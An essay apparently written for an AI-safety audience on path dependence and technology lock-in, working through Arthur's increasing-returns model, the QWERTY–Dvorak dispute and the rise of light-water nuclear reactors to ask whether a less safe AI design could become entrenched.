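# Path dependence and paradigm lock-in in AI technology

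## What lock-in is and when it does harm

Lock-in occurs when a technology dominates its field because people adopted it early, and then becomes costly to replace. Since the 1980s, economists have argued over whether it explains typewriter keyboard layouts, railway track widths and nuclear reactor designs. The same question now applies to AI, where almost every leading system relies on a handful of technical choices. There is little to regret if those choices won on merit and are still good ones. But if they won because an early lead made them too costly for later builders to abandon, designs that would be easier to make safe may have lost for reasons unrelated to their quality.

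Four terms describe most of these choices. Scaled deep learning means training large neural networks on large amounts of data and computation. These networks are webs of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers. The architecture is the network's fixed pattern of calculation, which designers choose before training sets the numbers. The usual one today is the transformer, introduced in 2017, which compares each piece of the input directly with the others. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data and picks up most of its general knowledge. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, for instance from people who rate the model's answers or from a program that checks them.

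### Arthur's model of two technologies

Textbook markets show diminishing returns. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, which has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once builders have used them, hydropower costs more and oil keeps a share of the market. Some technologies instead have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the more people use them, the more the next user gains by choosing them. Economists had known about these for a century but couldn't predict which of several rivals would win. Alfred Marshall's 1890 speculation that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start" didn't explain which firm that would be.

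Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, proposed treating a technology's good start as a matter of chance and following its consequences one adopter at a time. He set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

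In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks the technology with the higher payoff for them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. Everyone knows the current payoffs exactly. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract adopters. An outside observer knows everything except the order in which R- and S-adopters arrive.

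Suppose the payoffs are as follows, where nA and nB are the numbers who have already chosen A and B. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the same figures, adapted from Arthur's 1989 article, in a survey of the subject for EH.net.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.1 nA | 8 + 0.1 nB |
| S-adopter | 8 + 0.1 nA | 10 + 0.1 nB |

At first, R-adopters choose A and S-adopters choose B. S-adopters prefer B by 2 units, but each adopter in A's lead adds 0.1 units to A's relative value, so a lead of 20 cancels their preference. If adopters choose the leader when the two are tied in value, S-adopters switch to A at that point. Likewise, R-adopters switch to B when B leads by 20.

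Between those two limits, the lead follows a random walk, rising by one when an R-adopter arrives and falling by one when an S-adopter does, with equal chances. The limits are absorbing barriers, so the walk cannot come back from them. Once A leads by 20, everyone chooses A, which widens the lead and strengthens the reason to choose A. This is lock-in in the strict sense, a state in which no single adopter gains by leaving the dominant technology, even if all might gain by leaving together. The process is also path dependent, because its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options.

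For a fair walk, A's chance of winning equals its distance from the barrier where it loses, divided by the distance between the barriers. If neither technology starts ahead, A's chance is 20 out of 40, or 50%, and the contest lasts 400 adopters on average. If A starts 10 adopters ahead, its chance is 30 out of 40, or 75%. An observer can calculate these odds but can't say which technology will win. Once the contest is over, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect. When A leads by 100, an S-adopter gains 8 units by choosing A over B and an R-adopter gains 12, so neither would switch to B for a payment of 3 or 4.

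No one has reason to call that outcome bad, since A and B are mirror images. Suppose instead that B improves faster, by 0.15 per adoption rather than 0.1. After 100 adoptions of B, the next R-adopter would get 23 from it and the next S-adopter 25. After 100 adoptions of A, they would get 20 and 18 from A. Both types end up better off with B, but A can still win because adopters compare what the two technologies offer now. If twenty R-adopters happen to arrive first, an S-adopter would then get 10 from either technology. The tie goes to A, and everyone after that also chooses A.

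How often this happens depends heavily on A's head start. Each adoption of B now raises the number of adopters A needs to win by one and a half, so the odds are strongly against A unless it starts well ahead.

| A's head start | A's chance if both gain 0.1 | A's chance if B gains 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | about 3.5% |
| 15 | 87.5% | about 18% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

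The results in the right-hand column are less alarming than Arthur's theory may sound. With these payoffs, a technology that improves 50% faster than its rival almost never loses because of luck in the order in which adopters arrive. It does lose if the rival has a sizeable head start, so the source of that head start, which could be a government programme or convenient existing hardware, deserves more attention than the luck that follows.

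Inferior outcomes can arise without luck. In another table from the 1989 article, which Puffert also reproduces, all adopters are alike, so their order of arrival doesn't matter. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 after every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A because its initial payoff is higher, and so everyone after chooses A too. B's payoff would have caught up with A's after 30 adoptions. Over a hundred adoptions, A's payoffs total 1,450, whereas B's would have totaled 1,750.

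### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur's leading mechanism is learning by using, in which a widely used technology gets more of the experience that makes its next variant more efficient and reliable. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once designs had accumulated hours in the air. Scale is a separate mechanism. Railways move each ton more cheaply as their traffic grows, so a region that happens to favour rail over road gives rail a cost advantage that attracts still more freight. Network effects are the gains each user gets when others use the same or a compatible technology. Puffert notes that a new railway nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines it connected to, even when its engineers would have preferred another.

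Expectations can cause lock-in before any of these gains arrive. If buyers think that A will become the standard, they choose A, and their choice makes it the standard. Arthur remarks that such beliefs can fulfil themselves "even if founded on very little". In Arthur's 1989 analysis, rational forecasts of later adopters' choices can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

It matters which of these is at work because they do not all last. Learning can run out, and if the payoffs to both technologies level off after enough use, the barriers in Arthur's model may never close in and the two can share the market indefinitely. Adopters with sufficiently different needs can also keep two technologies alive. Into the 1920s, cotton manufacturers used both the ring spindle, which was more efficient, and the older mule, which could handle a wider range of cotton. Lock-in is also hard to measure. Stan Liebowitz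 and Stephen Margolis, the theory's most persistent critics, argue in a paper on network effects that the steep fall in the cost of many new technologies comes less from scale than from rapid technical progress. If that is right, falling costs are poor evidence of lock-in, because a rival's costs would have fallen too.

Increasing returns explain why newcomers join the leader, but established users stay because of switching costs, which are whatever an adopter must spend or lose to move to another technology. The track gauge that George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts is still in use, although none of the track or rolling stock of the 1830s is. A railway almost never replaces its rails and wheels at the same time, so new parts of either kind have to fit the existing gauge. Spain kept a different gauge from France because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

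### Options that never get a second trial

In Arthur's model, adopters know how much they would benefit from each technology, but people often have to use a new technology to find out. The economist Robin Cowan, who wrote the best-known study of lock-in among nuclear reactors, showed that this ignorance can also cause lock-in.

Adopters can get stuck with the worse of two options after a few unlucky trials. Suppose that A succeeds in half of its uses and B in 60%, that nobody knows either figure, and that adopters pick whichever has the better record. If B fails in its first three trials, which happens about one time in sixteen, everyone will use A. Further use measures A's success rate more precisely, but B's record stays at three failures out of three because nobody tries it again. The opposite error, overrating an option, tends to correct itself because a good record attracts more trials,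 which reveal the option's true success rate.

Part of the difficulty is that the adopter who gives B another chance bears the whole burden of the trial, while most of the benefit goes to later adopters, who learn from it. A central planner could take that benefit into account. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a sequence of choices under such a planner and finds that central control can raise the expected value of the whole process. One technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best, because a sensible planner also stops running trials at some point.

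In AI, this mechanism may matter more than Arthur's. Suppose researchers tested an idea on a small network, with the wrong hardware or too little data, and then dropped it. Later researchers can learn very little from the published failure about how the idea would perform today, but it gives them a reason to use their computing time on other ideas.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Which technology wins may depend on history even when no one has made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that they think the literature conflates, and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats.

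First-degree path dependence means only that early choices have lasting effects. If VHS and Beta were equally good and one had to become the standard, VHS may have won by chance, leaving nobody worse off. Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turned out badly but nobody could have known it would. For example, buyers might have chosen VHS before anyone could tell that Beta would become the better format, and later regretted it. Third-degree path dependence requires that people failed to take a better option that was known and feasible at the time. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta but chosen VHS because each believed the others wanted it. Liebowitz and Margolis also include the case in which everyone now knows that switching together would be worth the cost, yet nobody switches.

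Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable mistake, because only in that case did the people involved have a feasible way to get a better result. From here on, "avoidable lock-in" means lock-in to an inferior option when a better one was known and feasible at the time of choice.

Liebowitz and Margolis think such avoidable mistakes are very rare. A mistake is avoidable only if somebody knows that B is better, and whoever knows it has a chance to profit. In the example where B improves by 0.15, suppose that A has 100 adopters and B has none. An S-adopter who chooses B alone gets 10 instead of 18. If all later adopters moved to B together, S-adopters would do better than on the old path once 160 people had adopted B before them, and R-adopters once 240 had. A company that owned B could sell to early adopters at a loss and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model excludes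 this by assuming that no one owns the technologies. Where payoffs depend on how many people end up using a technology, as with most standards, informed buyers who expect a large market may not need the subsidy, since they can all see that the others should choose B too.

The video formats support this view fairly well. Sony's Beta had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS cassettes were larger and recorded for longer, which buyers wanted, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one despite Beta's head start. Puffert accepts that Beta was not the better system for home use, but cites research by Cusumano and colleagues in which feedback still played a part, as manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

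The British coal wagon is a harder case for the sceptics. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons. According to research by Scott that Puffert reports, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have come only after most of the old wagons had gone. People knew of the better option, but the small wagons stayed in use for decades, until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Whether the mistake was avoidable in the strict sense depends on what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

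Puffert's broader reply is that people normally have imperfect foresight about a new technology, so most of the interesting cases will be of the second degree, and these can be very expensive. This seems right, and it changes the question to ask about AI. Safety researchers want to know whether switching architectures would be worthwhile now. Whether engineers in 2017 overlooked a better one is a historical question, and a mistake they couldn't have foreseen can be as worth correcting as one they should have avoided.

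Claims about what a neglected technology could have become cannot be tested. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars with equal development, and others have said the same of electric cars. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can refute this, because it depends on what people would know today if they had spent their research money differently. The same objection applies to anyone who says that a neglected kind of AI would by now be as capable as the transformer, and safer, and to anyone who is sure that it would not be.

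### Accident and unpriced harm

A less safe design can win in two ways. It may win by historical accident, through a head start and increasing returns, even though the safer design would have served its buyers at least as well. Or it may win because it serves its buyers best while other people bear the risk, which economists call an externality. The second kind of win doesn't depend on luck or increasing returns, so it would happen again if history were rerun.

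*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a short essay on the website undsoc.org, shows how easily the two are confused. It describes technologies that get stuck in an approach carrying "substantial public risk", and says that light-water reactors, the dominant type of nuclear plant, blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". If the alternatives were cheaper as well as safer, the utilities that bought light-water reactors paid more than they had to, and accident is a plausible explanation. If the alternatives were safer but more expensive, the utilities had an ordinary reason to reject them.

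Unpriced harm and lock-in need different remedies. Suppose there are no increasing returns, A is worth 10 to its buyer and B is worth 9, and each use of A imposes an expected loss of 3 on strangers. Everyone buys A. A tax or legal liability of 3 lowers A's value to the buyer to 7, so the next buyer chooses B regardless of what others do. Giving B a head start would have no lasting effect, because buyers would return to A once the support stopped. In the first worked example, a charge of 3 on A after it has a lead of 100 changes no one's choice, because even after the charge A is better by 5 for an S-adopter and by 9 for an R-adopter. With increasing returns, the remedy has to be large enough to overcome the whole lead, move many adopters at once, or come before the lead exists.

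Both causes can operate together. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels by technologies and institutions that grew up together under increasing returns, and the damage from burning the fuel falls largely on people other than the buyer. The standard remedy is a carbon price equal to the damage. Narita (2011), in *Climate Policy as Expectation Management*, uses a simple model to show that the same price can lead to different results where clean technologies have network effects, because the cut in emissions can depend on what firms believe about future policy and about each other's choices. Both causes could also apply to AI. A customer who wants the most capable system may have little reason to pay for a safer design if the worst failures would harm strangers, and even less if all the tools and trained staff were suited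 to the riskier design.

Lock-in can also make people safer. Arthur illustrates his theory with an island where the first motorists may drive on either side of the road. Chance decides which side prevails, and after that no driver gains by switching, which is good because everyone is safer driving on the same side. Learning by using improves reliability along with performance, so a dominant design that engineers have studied for years may be safer in practice than a promising rival that few people have run.

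These distinctions give three tests for each case. The first is what reinforces the choice. The evidence has to show that each adoption made the technology more useful to the next adopter, and whether it still does. Popularity isn't enough, because a technology that is simply better will also be popular. The second is whether a better option was known and feasible when people chose, and for whom it was better. If the alternative would have reduced risk to the public but left buyers worse off, the case points to unpriced harm; if it would have been better for buyers too, the case points to accident. The third is how hard it is to switch: how much equipment, code and training an adopter would have to replace, whether that adopter could switch alone, and how much harder switching becomes with each year of delay.

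## The QWERTY keyboard

The usual arrangement of letters on an English-language keyboard dates from the early 1870s and takes its name, QWERTY, from the first six letters of the top row. It became the standard example of lock-in after the economic historian Paul David described its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). David argued that typists, employers and manufacturers had reinforced an early choice until the industry was stuck with "the wrong system". Researchers disagree about whether a better layout was available and, if so, how much better it was.

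### How one layout took over

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see it print. Typebars that moved in quick succession tended to jam. If one stuck near the paper, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist didn't find out until lifting the carriage. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the machine with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last adjustments.

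The layout's head start was small. David puts the number of QWERTY machines in the United States at not much over 5,000 at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were soon selling typewriters without typebars, which did not need Sholes's arrangement. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard that put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

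David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington from the start. A typist who had memorised a layout was useful only to an office with matching machines. As businesses bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave businesses more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Employers had little reason to pay for training in a different layout, because typists could take the skill to another firm. Typists would also have had to unlearn a habit to change layouts, while manufacturers whose machines had no typebars could rearrange the keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

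David compared the adoption of QWERTY to drawing balls at random from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. In this simple version, the share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between none and all. One colour takes over only if the leading colour's chance of being drawn exceeds its share of the urn. David assumed this stronger feedback for keyboards, but his article has no figures on how typists responded to QWERTY's lead.

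The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice came from a layout patented in 1936 by August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and W. L. Dealey. It put the most common letters in the home row. David reported that Dvorak typists had long held most of the world's speed records. He also cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining within the typists' first ten days back at full-time work.

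### The Dvorak trials

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes how they checked the Navy claim. Several large libraries could not find the Navy report, but a copy turned up at Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The report lists no authors, but Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself. Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. He also owned the patent on his keyboard and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for his earlier keyboard research.

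The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists trained further on QWERTY and improved by 28% from 29 words a minute. But the Navy measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, so a like-for-like figure would be around 50%. The Dvorak group also had above-average dexterity and typed far below the Navy's standard, so they probably had room to improve on any keyboard.

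In the 1950s the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, commissioned Strong to test whether switching to Dvorak was worthwhile. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued to practise, as did ten QWERTY typists of matched skill on their own keyboards, and the QWERTY group improved faster. In his 1956 report, Strong also found the Dvorak typists less accurate and advised the government against the change.

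Strong's second phase gave both groups the same extra practice, so it made the comparison an employer needs when deciding whether to retrain typists. But he tested only twenty people, and he had prior involvement in the dispute as a former chair of the office-machine section of the American Standards Association. Two later studies reported in *Reason* support his estimate of the retraining time. After 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY, and typists at Oregon State University had recovered up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

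Ergonomic studies suggest that Dvorak is only a few percent faster than QWERTY once a typist has mastered it. The *Fable* cites three estimates, listed as 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011). Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated a skilled typist's hands on several layouts and got 5.4%. Their analysis also explains why the gap is so small. Dvorak puts 67% of the typing on the home row, against about a third for QWERTY, and shares the work more evenly between the hands. But QWERTY often puts successive letters under different hands, and people type such pairs faster because one hand can move into place while the other strikes.

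Some estimates are higher. Norman and Fisher mention a calculation by Card, Moran and Newell with a maximum gain of 11%. Joyce and Moxley (1989), in *Comparing Children's Typing Skills Using the Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards*, cite a 1980 review in which Yamada put Dvorak users 15 to 20% ahead in timed copying and 25 to 50% ahead in routine work. Comparisons between existing users of the two layouts are hard to interpret because people who learn an unusual keyboard may already be keener typists. The models avoid that problem but depend on assumptions about how fingers move.

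The size of the gain matters because retraining takes about 100 hours. A typist who becomes 5% faster saves three minutes per hour, so needs 2,000 hours of typing to recover those 100 hours.

| Gain in speed from Dvorak | Hours of typing needed to recover 100 hours | Years, at two hours per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | about 4,350 | almost 9 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4 |
| 6.2% | about 1,600 | just over 3 |
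| 20% | 500 | 1 |
| 40% | 250 | 6 months |

The table slightly overstates Dvorak's advantage, because most of the typists in these studies had only just regained their old speed after 100 hours. They might also have improved by practising on QWERTY for the same number of hours. A 5% difference gives someone who already types well little reason to switch, although a beginner with no habit to unlearn might still be better off starting with Dvorak.

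### David's reply

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, attacked the sceptics' reasoning rather than argue over the historical evidence. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called such arguments circular, because they assume that markets correct their mistakes and then take the absence of a correction as proof that there was no mistake. A firm works out what is profitable given the typists and machines it already has, which does not show whether everyone would have been better off learning another layout in the first place. He added that comparing keyboards today leaves out the losses a bad layout caused earlier typists, who worked on heavy manual machines.

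David also put the burden of proof on critics who say the market picked the best option, because economic theory gives no reason to presume that it does when each user's choice affects the value of the technology to others. He is right about that, but the claim that the industry chose the "wrong system" still needs evidence. The Navy trial was the most specific evidence he offered. Dvorak's layout also arrived some forty years after the industry had settled on QWERTY, so it can't be the better option that people overlooked in the 1890s. The Ideal keyboard could be, and David called it "more sensible", but he gave no typing speeds for it.

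### Design and accident

A single lucky contest explains very little about QWERTY's success, although popular histories trace it to one held in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, happened to use a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many contests and demonstrations, with fast typists on several machines. McGurrin won one in August 1888 at 95.8 words a minute, just ahead of May Orr at 95.2. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

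Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the rival keyboards had a fair chance and failed to surpass QWERTY. But their evidence is also consistent with David's mechanism. If the fastest typists on a Caligraph could keep up with those on a Remington, speed doesn't explain why the Caligraph's layout disappeared, but the advantage of sharing a layout might. In that case, one of several roughly equal keyboards became the standard, and no one lost much as a result.

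The mechanism of Sholes's machine is stronger evidence that the layout was not an accident. His typebars hung in a circle, in a different order from the keys. Bars from the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the circle, and bars from the bottom two rows around the other. E and R are neighbours on the keyboard, but a bar for another character hung between theirs. This counters a common objection to the jamming story, which Language Log's *QWERTY forever* quotes from *Smithsonian* magazine, that "er" is a frequent pair in English and its keys sit side by side. With only 44 bars for 26 letters and the other characters, Sholes still had to hang some letters next to each other, and he chose ones that rarely meet in English words, such as F and V or G and B. A rival theory links the layout to the needs of telegraph operators.

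The economist Neil Kay tested how well this worked by counting how often neighbouring bars would have moved in succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports his finding that in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a text of 145,000 words, the QWERTY layout produces 146 such pairs, or about one every thousand words. Dvorak's layout on the same machine would have produced 2,358, about one every sixty words, and an alphabetical layout even more. QWERTY suited the machine Sholes built it for, and a typist in 1873 would have been worse off with Dvorak.

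Kay has drawn different conclusions from this work. In 2011 he thought that the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur, but in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, and again with Galbraith, he argued that QWERTY was a creative design and no accident of history. Much of the difference comes from the meaning of "accident". David's 1999 reply uses the word for any cause unrelated to a later analyst's question, even a deliberate choice. Sholes's letters show that he cared about speed, but he expected only about 25 to 30 words a minute from his machine and thought the long stroke of the keys set the limit. It was an accident in David's sense that touch typists inherited a layout built around the typebars, even though the layout was carefully engineered and so not an accident in the ordinary sense.

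### After the typebar

Kay's count explains why Sholes chose QWERTY, but that reason stopped applying as the machines changed. Typewriters that let typists see what they were printing appeared in the mid-1890s and soon dominated. Their typebars could still collide at the paper, but the order of the bars mattered less. IBM's Selectric replaced the bars with a rotating ball in 1961, and computers have no moving type.

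Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY lasted because it also suits the hands. Six of the ten most common letter pairs in English, and four of the five most common triples, alternate between left and right. Alternation helps even more on a computer, where fast typists press one key before releasing the last. Galbraith and Kay tried ten other arrangements that would also have avoided jams, and none did better. But fifteen letter groups are a weak basis for ranking keyboards, and Dvorak still did better in Norman and Fisher's model, which typed continuous text. Hand alternation also doesn't explain why the makers of machines without typebars moved from the Ideal keyboard to QWERTY around 1900. The simplest explanation is still that so many typists already knew QWERTY.

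Today a user can change layouts without buying anything. The Apple IIc, on sale when David wrote, had a switch for this, and Anson, Simpson and colleagues note that every major operating system now includes Dvorak. Very few people use it. Remapping removes the cost of equipment but not the 100 hours of retraining. Someone who switches will also meet QWERTY on almost every shared computer, which gives beginners a reason to learn it. Galbraith and Kay therefore go too far when they take Dvorak's low use as a strong sign that QWERTY's survival no longer depends on its history.

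QWERTY's persistence limits how much better Dvorak can plausibly be. Apple advertised that Dvorak was 20 to 40% faster. If so, a person who typed for two hours a day could make up the time spent retraining within a year, without waiting for an employer or anyone else to switch. David's charge of circularity has less force here, since the person who retrains also gets the benefit. Some people may not know about Dvorak or may dislike retraining, but it would be odd for so many heavy typists to pass up a gain that large. A 5% gain is much easier to pass up, particularly for people who don't type quickly. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists.

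Larger improvements were possible without a new layout. Norman and Fisher report an estimate by Kinkead that typists would gain at least 7% from not having to press the return key at the end of each line, which is more than most estimates of Dvorak's advantage. Word processors removed the need for that keystroke while keeping QWERTY.

QWERTY is probably locked in, but only weakly, and the lock-in probably does little harm. Shared habits helped it win and still help keep it in place, but nobody has shown that people passed over a much better keyboard when they chose it, or that switching together now would be worth the trouble. QWERTY's dominance and a rival's claim of better results do not establish harmful lock-in. Testing such a claim takes a trial like Strong's, which gives both groups equal practice and includes the cost of switching, preferably run by someone with no stake in the result.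 Dvorak's own trial did not properly meet any of these conditions, yet economists repeated its ten-day figure for years. Checking that figure took only twenty typists, while most technologies cost far more to test.

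## Light-water reactors

Good evidence is much harder to get for nuclear reactors than it was for keyboards, because comparing two types means building both and running them for years. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, whose cores are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces their dominance to the US Navy, which adopted and developed them early for submarines. He argues that light water was entrenched by the time other types were ready for the civilian market. People who believe that lock-in kept the world from adopting a safer reactor often cite his study, although his own claim is more cautious.

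### Coolants and moderators

A reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Each split releases neutrons that go on to split other atoms. The neutrons start out too fast to split uranium efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A coolant carries the heat away. The moderator and coolant largely determine what fuel the reactor needs and what happens if the cooling fails.

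Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched by raising its share of uranium-235, an easily split isotope, from under 1% to a few percent. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure stops the water from boiling, and steam forms in a separate loop. In a boiling-water reactor, the water turns to steam in the core.

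Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor can run on natural uranium. But it is expensive to extract, since ordinary water contains only about one part in 5,000. Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and a gas, such as carbon dioxide, as the coolant. They can also run on natural uranium, which mattered in the 1950s to countries without an enrichment plant, but their cores are large.

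### From submarines to power stations

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Water made a compact core possible and shielded the crew from radiation. According to Cowan, Rickover chose water before other studies were complete. The Navy launched its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in January 1954, two and a half years after Congress authorised it. The second, the *Seawolf*, had a less reliable sodium-cooled reactor, which the Navy replaced with a pressurised-water reactor after a few years.

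Nobody yet knew which type would make the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites a 1954 comparison in which Theodore Stern estimated the cost per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder (which makes more fuel than it uses), 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. Stern added that even the gap between the lowest and highest estimates might be within the margin of uncertainty.

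After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the American government began to care more about building a civilian reactor quickly than about comparing designs. In December 1953, President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Rofer (2015) recounts in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* that the fastest way to act on the speech was to adapt a reactor that Rickover's team was designing for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running within four years.

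Meanwhile, the number of reactor types engineers were discussing fell from about 100 in 1955 to about 12 in 1958. Many of the hundred were no doubt poor ideas, but few of them had failed a test. American experimental reactors had covered only about half a dozen types by then. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The Navy's two main reactor contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also finished or begun eight power reactors in America and Europe.

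### Orders before results

The contractors then spent their own money to extend their lead. In 1963, General Electric sold a New Jersey utility a complete boiling-water plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 such fixed-price plants, on which both manufacturers lost heavily. After the offers ended in mid-1966, utilities ordered another 44 plants within a year and a half and took on the risk of cost overruns themselves.

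Liebowitz and Margolis describe selling to early adopters at a loss as a remedy for lock-in, but the tactic works just as well for a well-funded leader. The reactor companies that were already ahead used it, and Gillespie and colleagues note that other potential manufacturers could not afford the same losses.

Utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale commercial light-water plants came online. That was nearly a third of the roughly 222 gigawatts they ordered between 1963 and 1975, when orders virtually stopped. The plants they ordered were also much larger than any with a track record. In 1968, the average reactor ordered was to produce 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200.

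The cost forecasts were badly wrong. Gillespie and colleagues report that plants begun in 1974–75 cost an average of 440% more than those begun in 1966–67, after adjusting for inflation. The researchers could not separate the causes, which probably included larger designs, inexperienced buyers and new safety rules.

Rising costs complicate the case for lock-in, which depends on increasing returns. Cowan cites an estimate by Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. Any such savings were far too small to offset the cost increases. Reliability improved, but American light-water plants took three decades to go from 50% of their maximum output to 90%. In the 1960s, buyers were responding mainly to expected gains. Arthur's theory allows for lock-in through expectations, and the buyers' expectations about cost were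 false.

Buyers also did not bear the full cost of a possible accident. General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner could owe. The cap gave every buyer less reason to pay extra for a safer plant. It applied to other reactor types too, so it doesn't explain why light-water reactors beat them.

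### Europe switches and Canada does not

In the 1950s, Britain and France were building gas-graphite reactors, and this type seemed likely to dominate. John Lindberg, writing in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, points out that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors also owed their early lead to the military. Operators could refuel them while they ran, which suited the production of plutonium for bombs. Without the submarine programme, the world might have settled on a reactor derived from weapons production, which would not have been a choice on civilian merit either.

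France hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread its gas-graphite reactor design across the continent. But the United States offered Euratom's members subsidies that covered only reactor types tested in America, which helped General Electric, Westinghouse and their European subsidiaries. The boom in American orders then convinced European utilities that light-water reactors were a breakthrough. Cowan adds that Europe's willingness to abandon its own technology reassured American buyers. Each side treated the other's orders as evidence for the technology, although neither had results from full-scale plants.

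France switched to light water in 1969. Britain moved from its first gas-graphite stations to an advanced gas-cooled reactor, then chose a heavy-water design in 1974, dropped it a few years later and eventually built a pressurised-water reactor. The advanced gas-cooled reactors had a troubled start. Cowan reports that from the mid-1980s they looked more reliable than other types, but by then Britain had decided to switch to another design.

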